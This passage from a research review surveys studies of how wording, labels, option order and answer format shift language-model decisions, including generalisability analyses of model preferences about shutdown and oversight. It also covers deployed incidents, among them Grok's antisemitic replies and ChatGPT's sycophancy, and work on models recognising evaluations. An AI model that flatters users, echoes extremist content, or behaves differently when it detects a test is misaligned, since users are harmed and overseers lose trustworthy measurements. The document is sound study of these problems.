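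Swapping the labels is good evidence of what the models respond to, but poor evidence of how often everyday rewording would change their behaviour. Few business partners would use "cooperate" to mean betrayal, and a hurried person might misread the rules too. Both models date from 2024, and 20 runs per condition are too few to detect moderate effects. Reasoning had mixed effects. When the game was unnamed and the labels were swapped, GPT-4o chose by the consequences less often if it reasoned first, apparently because it recognised the game. In the neutral version with the letters swapped, reasoning had the opposite effect.

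Ong recommends describing tasks in neutral, symbolic terms. This may make a model's reasoning easier to study, but a trust record gathered using labels like X and Y would then have to also apply to business messages, which are full of words with connotations.

### Ten ways to ask for a division of money

In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the instruction by hand and gave each one to eight models ten times. One template reads, "Decide how to distribute them between you and a participant." The default sum was $10.

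Most models usually split the money equally. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly departed from an equal split in any condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and, to a lesser extent, Mixtral were much more erratic, and the share Gemini kept varied sharply with small changes in the instruction. Gemini also gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" than when it used "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency.

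The consistency of DeepSeek and Claude is encouraging, but an equal split is an obvious convention and may keep answers stable the way a correct answer would. People don't follow it closely; Einwiller and colleagues cite a review in which people in dictator games gave away 28% on average. A model that always splits $10 equally might still give varying answers about a late refund, for which no such convention exists.

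Ten repeats of each of ten wordings would be a good basis for estimating ρ, the intraclass correlation, but the published plots pool all 100 answers, so they mix differences between wordings with run-to-run variation at a temperature of 1. A model could look erratic in these plots just because it answers randomly under every wording. Each model also converted its own free-form reply into numbers, which could have added errors. The BTC result is less open to these objections because it compares two whole sets of answers.

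Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt. Replacing "You are a helpful assistant." with a similarly short, neutral prompt usually made little difference, though Mixtral was the main exception. Long system prompts modelled on those of commercial products made several models more generous, but these prompts contain many instructions and are not paraphrases of the short ones.

### The letter on the option

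Games often label the actions with letters, such as A and B. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested whether the letters influence a model's choice. Open-weight models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B, played repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The payoffs were random, so neither letter was better on average.

The researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activity, and used that estimate to calculate which action would have the highest payoff. When the best action was A, the language model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best action was B, the language model gave it a much lower probability, which varied widely from game to game. The researchers then changed which letter came first in the prompt, and the extra probability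 stayed with the letter A instead of moving to the first option.

An evaluator would therefore need to vary the letters as well as the order to remove this bias. If the first company's template always used A for approval, some of the refund agent's 98 successes could reflect a bias toward the letter A. The probabilities became more even when the prompt included the estimate of the opponent's strategy, so the bias may be weaker when a request states the relevant considerations.

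The effect is not universal. In Ong's neutral game, swapping X and Y reduced cooperative choices by at most 14 percentage points and increased them slightly in one case. Sobotka and colleagues studied a related failure, in which a model does not act on its own estimate of the opponent. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, this failure largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. These results do not measure letter bias directly.

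A label can also change who appears to be speaking. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) showed four small models a string of irrelevant facts, such as "The sky is blue", before each move in a repeated game. One version introduced the string as unrelated text and the other as a message from the partner. They used each model's action probabilities to calculate the chance that it would switch actions between rounds. Attributing the string to the partner raised that chance by 5 to 16 percentage points. But the attribution adds a claim about the partner, and a person might have reason to be cautious with a partner who sends odd messages too.

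### Reasoning models and the order of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, with ten runs per condition, and defined order consistency as

1 − average of |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which the model chose a given gamble under the two orders. A score of 1 means that the order made no difference.

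Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost unaffected by order, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash were strongly affected. The 360 human participants were closer to the reasoning models in this respect. The difference between the two groups of models remained when the researchers tested eight of them with the opening words changed from "You will be provided with" to "Here are" or "Please consider".

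Some of the difference in scores could be noise. A model that chose at random regardless of order would score about 0.82 with ten runs per order, because the two observed shares would rarely match exactly. The conversational models were a little less decisive than the reasoning models, which lowers their scores slightly. This reduction seems too small to explain the strong order effects that Ge and colleagues report.

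A more important limit is that a model can calculate the average value of each gamble, which is $4,000 for the first and $3,500 for the second. The reasoning models' choices closely matched those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher average, and the order cannot affect such a player's choice. The question has no correct answer, since a cautious person may reasonably prefer the certain $3,500, but comparing averages always favors the first gamble. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference.

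Reasoning helped much less with moral dilemmas, which offer nothing similar to calculate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on changes to how the prompt asked for a verdict. The flip rate was 19.4%, not far below the 22–28% of the ordinary models. Verdicts were least stable on the dilemmas that prompted the most checking in the models' written reasoning. A late refund is probably more like the dilemmas than the gambles, unless the shop's policy gives the agent something to calculate.

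### Careful paraphrases and an inconsistent pilot

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts about minor emergencies. In one, a healthy dog is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model must decide which to deal with first. Four human raters always chose the object. In the main test, nine models put the person or animal first in 7% to 79% of responses.

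Li and colleagues also tested whether such rates depend on the wording. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrase every prompt. Two other language models checked that each paraphrase had the same meaning, kept all the constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. Both had to approve a paraphrase on every point, and 262 passed. The researchers read 50 of these and found no change of meaning. They then ran each paraphrase four times per model and matched it to the original responses.

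The filtering makes it unlikely that a changed choice reflects a changed meaning. However, the paraphrases had to keep the two options in their original order, so the experiment didn't test the effect of order, which often matters elsewhere. The measures are also totals over all the prompts, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out. Such changes would be hard to detect in some models because their choices vary even when the prompt stays the same. In four identical runs of each original prompt, MiniMax M3 chose each option at least once on 75% of the prompts, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.

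A smaller test in the same paper separates the effects of wording and content. Li and colleagues had two models assess the risks to each side before choosing, then edited those assessments in the conversation. For dots3-note-prev, paraphrasing the assessments lowered the share of object-first choices from 97.1% to 91.4%, while removing the conclusion about which risk was greater lowered it to 81.5%. For Qwen3.5-27B, paraphrasing changed the share by only one point, and removing the conclusion had no reliable effect. In three Qwen models, the researchers also edited sentences in the written reasoning that gave people or animals priority over property. Replacing such a sentence with a neutral one lowered, by 10 to 15 points, the share of responses that put the person or animal first. Paraphrasing it did not have the same effect.

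A five-day pilot in 2026 looked for wording effects in alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. The team gave 14 models 26 variations of prompts that tested honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). The variations ranged from typing errors to changes of tone. In the sycophancy test, the variations changed almost all the models' scores by more than reruns did, but the evidence for wording effects was weaker in the other two tests. The effects varied in direction and size across models and tests. More capable models were not consistently steadier, and deeper rewordings did not consistently have larger effects.

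Presenting the situation as hypothetical stood out among the variations because it consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few older Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. A different answer may also be appropriate when the situation is hypothetical.

The pilot could easily have missed real effects. It used only seven base prompts, with 20 runs of each original and four of each variation. In the honesty and persuasion tests, where each run either passed or failed, four runs can only give a score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Many original scores were close to one end of the scale, which left little room for change in one direction. The inconsistent results are therefore equally weak evidence for and against a general wording effect.

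### Distance from the original meaning

The table lists the main results, starting with the edits that stayed closest to the original meaning.

| Edit | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing two gambles | Ge and colleagues | Strong effect on conversational models, almost none on reasoning models |
| Changing which action has the letter A | Sobotka and colleagues | The extra probability followed the letter |
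| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 22.5% of verdicts flipped, in a sample with many fragile cases |
| Paraphrasing a model's earlier risk assessments | Li and colleagues | Object-first choices fell by 6 points in one model and 1 point in the other |
| Rewording a neutral instruction in ten ways | Einwiller and colleagues | Two of eight models very steady, two or three erratic |
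| Changing, adding or removing a small detail | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 7.5% of verdicts flipped, close to the noise floor |
| Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with letters | Ong | Cooperation fell by 0 to 25 points |
| Changing the narrator or the forum's vocabulary | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 24.3% of verdicts flipped |
| Attributing filler text to the partner | Lorè and colleagues | Chance of switching actions rose by 5 to 16 points |
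| Removing the request for a verdict | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 55% of verdicts changed |

Edits further down the table depart more from the original meaning, but their effects do not increase steadily. The last row has the highest flip rate, yet some edits near the top had large effects without changing the meaning, and changes to small details further down had little effect. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and measures differ. Even so, an evaluator should not assume that a trust record will transfer from one request to another just because they mean the same thing.

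The position in the table also affects what a flip is evidence of. A new verdict after a change of narrator may be a sensible response to a different account, but there is no such reason for a new choice when two gambles only swap places. A partner who copies the first company's template but puts "REFUSE" before "APPROVE" could see the refund agent's behavior change more than a partner who rewrites every sentence but keeps the options in order.

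## Studies that divide the variation between model and wording

A flip rate shows that phrasing matters, but not whether a new template would make every agent stricter, only the refund agent, or only the refund agent on late claims. An experimenter can separate these possibilities with a crossed design, running every model on every item in every phrasing several times.

### Crossed designs

Suppose two refund agents handle the same late claims under two templates. Agent A approves 80% under the first template and 60% under the second, while Agent B approves 60% under the first and 80% under the second. Each agent and each template averages 70%, so neither factor has a main effect, meaning an effect averaged over everything else in the experiment. All the systematic variation comes from the interaction between agent and template. An evaluator who tested only Agent A might conclude that the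 second template makes agents stricter, although it makes Agent B more lenient.

Three factors (model, phrasing and item) produce three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. The three-way interaction covers cases such as one agent becoming stricter under the second template, but only on late claims. The residual is the variation between identical runs. If each combination is run only once, an effect specific to that combination cannot be distinguished from noise, so the residual merges with the three-way interaction.

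When Romanou and colleagues divided the variation in Brittlebench, they treated the altered versions of each question as nested within that question. Their estimate of the variation due to the prompt therefore doesn't distinguish a change that harms performance on every question from one that harms it on only a few.

### The generalisability coefficient

Psychologists developed generalisability theory in the 1960s to find out how far a person's test score depends on the choice of examiner, questions or occasion. Its main result, the generalisability coefficient, is the share of variation in a measured score that a fresh set of measuring conditions would reproduce. Suppose the score is a model's profile, the pattern of its answers over a set of outcomes, and the experimenter can measure it with different instruments, or ways of asking. The coefficient is then

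G = V(model × outcome) / [V(model × outcome) + V(model × instrument × outcome) / n + V(residual) / (n × r)]

- V(model × outcome) is the variance in the models' profiles that stays the same whichever instrument the experimenter uses.
- V(model × instrument × outcome) is the variance that appears when a model's profile changes with the instrument in its own way.
- V(residual) is the variance between repeated runs.
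- n is the number of instruments, and r is the number of repeats with each.

As with effective sample size, more repeats reduce only the residual, while more instruments reduce both sources of error. The formula leaves out shifts that affect all models alike, because they don't change how the models compare.

### Five ways to ask for a preference

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied this method to research on AI welfare, where different teams had reached conflicting conclusions about what models prefer. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. Hung used five instruments and ran each combination five times:

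- a choice between two described states of affairs;
- a points game in which one option carries a cost on a numerical scale, scored by the level at which the model stops taking the points;
- the same kind of game with the cost described in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another;
- a prediction of a choice that the model is about to make.

The five scores have different units, so Hung standardised them for each model and instrument. Three models lacked scores for some combinations, so the analysis covered the other five models. The variance divided as follows:

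| Source | What it captures | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Preferences that all models and instruments share | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | Changes of instrument that affect all models' profiles alike | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | A model's own preferences, stable across instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | A model's own preferences, specific to one instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
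| Residual | Differences between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

With one instrument and one repeat, the coefficient is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) = 0.0279 / 0.5521 ≈ 0.051

With five of each, it is

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.08028 ≈ 0.348

One answer per outcome from one instrument is therefore very weak evidence of how models' preferences differ. Even 25 answers per outcome, spread over five instruments, give a reliability well below 0.80, the usual minimum for decisions about individual cases.

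### The 87.6% share and the simulated null

Hung's headline finding is that 87.6% of the model-specific signal depends on the instrument. This percentage is 0.1963 divided by the sum of 0.1963 and 0.0279. The sum excludes the residual and everything the models have in common, so 87.6% is not the instrument's share of all variation in the answers.

This share would be above zero even if instruments made no difference, because every instrument has some measurement error and some are more precise than others. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed profile that underlay its results on all five instruments. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that fitted the verbal scale poorly. Measurement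 error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

### Why more instruments help more than more repeats

Doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. With one instrument and unlimited repeats, the coefficient would approach 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963), or about 0.12. With a total of 25 answers per outcome, the formula gives 0.12 for one instrument used 25 times, 0.35 for five instruments used five times each, and 0.57 for 25 instruments used once each.

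Hung calculated that reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, with five repeats each. This number is very uncertain. A textbook interval calculated from the published components for the coefficient of 0.348 runs from about 0.04 to 0.58, so the number of instruments required could be anywhere from about 15 to several hundred. The projection also assumes that new instruments would differ from one another as much as the existing five do.

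More test items may not help much either. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes, simple statistical models that estimate a property of a language model from its internal activity. With one wrapper (the text placed around the test items), the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

The same work shows that a count of phrasings can overstate their variety. Its 36 wrappers came from combining six versions of one component with six of another. Treating them as independent gave a coefficient of 0.629, compared with 0.257 when the analysis allowed for the shared components. If the first company made 36 refund templates by pairing six openings with six closings, they would vary far less than 36 templates written independently.

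### Human oversight and the other outcomes

Hung also calculated a separate coefficient for each outcome to show how consistent the differences between models were across instruments. The highest was 0.894, for whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight. The components for that outcome were 0.154 for stable differences between models, 0.047 for differences specific to an instrument and 0.223 for the residual. The next highest coefficients were 0.769 for the acceptance of criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model.

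Human oversight is the exception, but the same components give only about 0.36 for one instrument and one repeat. The human oversight result is also the best of 15 from five models, so a new study would probably find a somewhat lower value.

For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory, the estimated stable difference between models was zero. The models may be inconsistent about these outcomes, or they may agree. For weight deletion, the component specific to model and instrument was large (0.683), which suggests at least some inconsistency.

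Agreement between models also makes the coefficient of 0.348 less useful for evaluating a single agent. If every model dislikes repetitive work, knowing this helps to predict any one model's answers, but Hung's coefficient doesn't count shared preferences. Adding them to the numerator, and the shared instrument effects to the error, gives a coefficient for one model's ordering of the 15 outcomes. It is about 0.21 for one instrument with one repeat and 0.65 for five of each. These values are noticeably better, though one instrument is still a poor basis for prediction.

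### Why Hung's result does not measure paraphrase

Besides their wording, the five instruments differ in the tasks they set, the kinds of answer they require and the calculations that produce their scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable versions of one measurement only if they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. Hung's instruments don't meet this condition. The original plan included variations in wording, but Hung ran only one version, so the study contains no estimate of the effect of paraphrase.

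The correlations between instruments suggest that paraphrase would matter less. Averaged over the models, the forced-choice profile correlated at 0.99 with the profile from predicting that choice, and the profiles from the two points games correlated at 0.86. The forced choice had almost no correlation with the numerical points game (0.01) and a negative one with the verbal game (−0.29). The negative correlation could partly come from the scale's direction, because Hung had to write new wording for the favourable end of the verbal scale. But averages may hide disagreements between instruments about a particular model, so the high correlations don't establish that each model's preferences would stay the same under paraphrase.

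The missing models further limit the result. Hermes, a variant of Llama 3.1 70B, hit the length limit on 32% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the requests and gave zero for every scored item on the exchange-rate instrument. Llama 3.1 70B also lost some scores. Leaving these models out removes some variation that an evaluator would want to know about, because a model's refusals and unusable answers depend on the instrument.

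The project came from a short research sprint in August 2026, and all the calls took place within 102 minutes. Hung had planned an instrument that would observe choices in a task environment but did not build it, so the results concern only stated preferences. A refund agent's record contains actions, which may be more or less stable than its stated preferences. Standardisation also removed any tendency of an instrument to raise or lower all of a model's answers, so the same analysis would not detect a template that made the refund agent stricter on every kind of claim.

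### Safety scores under different scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calculated a coefficient for safety scores. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model received the questions directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools, another added a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers. The main analysis covered 60,112 responses.

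The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. It estimates how well differences between the models' overall safety scores would hold up with new scaffolds and benchmarks. Gringras excluded Gemini 3 Pro because it lacked valid sycophancy results, which left five models, too few for a precise estimate. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58. Using the data before exclusions lowered it to 0, and a method that could include all six models gave 0.37.

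Gringras's coefficient is close to Hung's 0.348, but the two measure different things. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the variance in Gringras's calculation. A model may resist sycophancy well and still repeat common misconceptions, so overall scores could generalise poorly even if wording had no effect. Gringras's coefficient is a good reason not to rely on one overall safety score, but weak evidence about phrasing.

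In the same study, the scaffold's main effect explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, yet map-reduce had large effects on individual models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. These changes nearly cancel out when averaged, like those of the two refund agents. Map-reduce often removed the answer options when it split up a question, so it changed the question's text as well as the procedure for answering it.

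Gringras also gave models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 4.8 points higher on bias and 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 ranked first on sycophancy with options, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first without them. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of answer format and scoring method.

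### A study in which the prompt explained little

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, attributed a much smaller share of the variation to the prompt. Sixteen models read transcripts of school mathematics lessons and rated several aspects of the teaching under different prompting strategies. The researchers compared each rating with an estimate of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, then divided the variance in the squared error. The main effect of the prompt accounted for 2%, that of the model for 7% and their interaction for 2%.

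These figures mostly describe average effects, so they may not contradict Hung's. The interaction of model, prompt and transcript accounted for another 14%, so changing the prompt altered a particular model's error on particular lessons. All the separately estimated terms that involve the prompt add up to about 24%, and a further 24% combines the four-way interaction with noise. The estimate for the main effect is imprecise, with an interval from 0 to 58%, so the data don't rule out a large average effect.

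Dividing the variance of the error can also hide changes in the ratings. If the best rating for a lesson is 3, ratings of 2 and 4 have the same squared error. A prompt that moved the model from 2 to 4 would appear to have no effect, although a school using the ratings would see a very different result. Hardy and Kim chose this measure to find out whether better prompts could improve the models' judgments, and for that purpose a small main effect is informative. It is much less informative about whether a rating obtained under one prompt would recur under another.

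### The choice of prompts and of what to measure

The share of variance explained by the prompt can differ widely between measures, even within a single experiment. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats of each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4% of the variance in their number.

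The 36% depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Five prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and several of these raised originality. Four others made minor changes to wording, format, order or spelling and produced originality scores similar to the baseline's. An experiment with only the minor changes would probably have attributed far less variance to the prompt. However, all the results come from one object. Originality scores averaged over many ideas may also be steadier than a single decision about a refund.

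Reliability coefficients also rise when the things being measured differ more from one another. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied how many brands models name when people ask for recommendations. With five runs per question, the coefficient was 0.96 for 250 different questions but 0.27 for five versions of one question about gifts, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. The low value mainly shows that the five versions were hard to tell apart amid the noise, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that answers will carry over between versions. The evidence is thin, since the low value comes from 150 answers and the versions included gifts for both men and women. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells this kind of audit, and withdrew some earlier results based on synthetic data.

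In a simulation by Zhu, a language model judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% could have a reliability coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers it graded differed in quality. A coefficient measured on preference questions therefore can't be used to estimate the one for refund decisions, even for the same model.

### Wording and answer format in one design

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of wording from that of answer format. Eleven open-weight models rated 189 interviews on an eight-symptom depression questionnaire. Lin crossed the models with five wordings of the instructions, two versions of the transcript and three answer formats: the digits 0 to 3, the letters A to D, and the same letters with their meanings reversed.

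The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between patients explained 10.5%. Wording explained 7.7% as a main effect and 4.2% through its interaction with the model. Answer format explained less as a main effect, 5.9%, but 15.8% through its interaction with the model. For a clinic that has already chosen a model, both effects matter, and they add up to 11.9% for wording and 21.7% for answer format.

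Three of the five wordings changed the task, for example by telling the model to treat any symptom the patient didn't mention as absent. The cleanest comparison was with a wording that only presented the model as an experienced psychiatrist. This changed a median of 7% of decisions about whether a patient had reached the screening threshold, while reversing the letters changed 20%. In a check on four of the models, rerunning the same prompts changed only one of 500 decisions, so noise is unlikely to explain either figure.

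Wording mostly raised or lowered scores for all patients together. It had much less effect on how patients compared with one another, and the relevant interactions accounted for only about 1.4% of the variance. The standard generalisability coefficient ignores these shared shifts, so Lin also reports dependability, a stricter version that counts them as error. With one model, one wording and one answer format, the standard coefficient is 0.37 and dependability is 0.11. If a template made the refund agent stricter on every late claim, the ranking of claims by strength might stay the same, but fewer customers would get refunds.

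The models in Lin's study had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. Lin also scored them by the probabilities they assigned to the answer labels, the method that Hua and colleagues criticised for exaggerating sensitivity. Stronger models that write out their answers may therefore vary less.

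## Evidence from deployed systems and from test-like wording

The operator of a deployed agent can edit its system prompt at any time, usually without telling the agent's partners. A few operators have published accounts of what such an edit did.

### A length limit in Claude Code

On 16 April 2026, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make the new model less wordy. The sentences limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3%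 drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

Two other faults from the same weeks had nothing to do with wording. From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code ran at a lower default level of reasoning effort. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic fixed both before it introduced the length limit, so the limit can't explain complaints that began in early March.

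For a customer who used Opus 4.6 throughout, the instructions changed on 16 April but the product name and model did not. A trust record that identified the agent by product and model would have pooled the outcomes from both periods. The change did not affect companies that used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so their records would not have shown it.

A partner would have had little chance of noticing such a small drop. Suppose new instructions lowered the refund agent's success rate from 98% to 95%. A partner would need about 600 independent outcomes from before the change and 600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. A trust model with decay would do worse, because it discards the older outcomes needed for the comparison.

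The 3% figure is imprecise. It comes from one of several evaluations, and Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor a noise floor, though a drop in both models is less likely to be chance. The drop was also not a paraphrase effect, because the length limit changed what the instructions asked for. A length limit should shorten the output, but surprisingly this one also made the code worse, perhaps because the extra text helps the model work through hard problems.

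### Grok and ChatGPT

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had put old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The company ran experiments to find the lines responsible and named three. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

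xAI also stated, in a passage that Wccftech quotes, that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, a few lines of text greatly changed the agent's conduct while the weights stayed the same. But xAI had an interest in blaming the instructions instead of the model, and the statement gives no rates of bad replies with and without the three lines. As in the Claude Code case, the lines changed the content of the instructions.

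Training and instructions are harder to separate in a case from April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mainly attributes this to training, which had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI first edited the system prompt, and began restoring the earlier model the next day. Willison (2025), a blogger, quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the model launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The message included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the edit helped. Results from its tests before release had generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

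### Why logs seldom isolate wording

Evidence that wording changed a deployed agent's conduct is rare, because to produce it an operator has to run the old and new instructions on the same requests with the same model, then publish the results. Anthropic and xAI did something like this, but only after the public had noticed a problem. Neither company compared two instructions with the same meaning.

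Ordinary logs are a poor substitute, because each request usually appears in only one wording, and different wordings tend to come from different users, tasks and dates. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes how its models came to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which added a description of a playful mentor to the system prompt. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic.

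The 78-fold difference combines the effects of the system prompt, the training and perhaps the users. OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins to training, which had rewarded creature metaphors in responses written under the Nerdy prompt. As the habit grew during training in responses with the prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy option, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. People who chose the Nerdy personality may also have asked different kinds of questions.

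Even an operator with full access to its logs has this difficulty. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The rate of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. The researchers could not attribute this variation to a single cause, partly because OpenAI updated the system prompts during the same periods.

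### Format and context in recognising tests

A tester can avoid these problems by controlling every word of a request, but the wording of tests may cause other problems. Many benchmark questions have rigid layouts, lettered options and invented names. If a model recognises such a question as a test and therefore behaves differently, its test results will not reliably predict how it behaves with real partners. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use.

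Some of the evidence comes from probes of models' internal activity. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real chats, which differ in both format and context. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a crossed design:

- tests in benchmark format, taken from three well-known benchmarks;
- tests in casual format, using the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark;
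- real use in casual format, consisting of requests that people had sent to a chatbot;
- real use in benchmark format, for which a language model rewrote those requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The table shows how often a probe of Llama 3.1 8B classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| Prompts used to train the probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
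|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual real use only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, in the first row, mostly detected format. It classified almost every real request that looked like a benchmark question as a test, and it missed every casual test. Rewriting the real requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark structure, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout and structure rather than formality.

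The second row suggests that a probe can also learn to detect context, but this evidence is weaker. An opening line of everyday dialogue has no obvious sign of being a test. Each kind of prompt also came from its own source, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the dialogue collection and the style of the rewritten questions. A stricter check would use new sources for all four kinds of prompt.

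Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked open-weight models directly whether prompts came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real request (0.5 is guessing). Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests came from format. The best of 37 models scored 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, but the best score on Devbunova's four kinds of prompt was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

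Larger models seem to rely more on context. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their decisions. In the three models with under 5 billion weights, layout and artificial-looking details made up at least 90% of the stated reasons. In the two largest, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, they still made up 66% and 60%. Reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose from at most 2% of the reasons to 18–20%, and recall of known benchmarks accounted for most of the remaining shift away from format. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

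Commercial models are better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, and newer models scored higher than older ones within each commercial family. But format may explain part of these scores too, because the tests were mostly chats, many of them short questions and answers, while the real transcripts included a larger share of coding sessions. Phrasing also affected the scores. AUROC was up to 0.08 lower when every model was given the same fixed set of questions than when the questions were chosen for each model.

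### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. If the models had behaved well mainly for the grader, they should have complied more often when told that the situation was real. Both statements reduced compliance by about the same amount.

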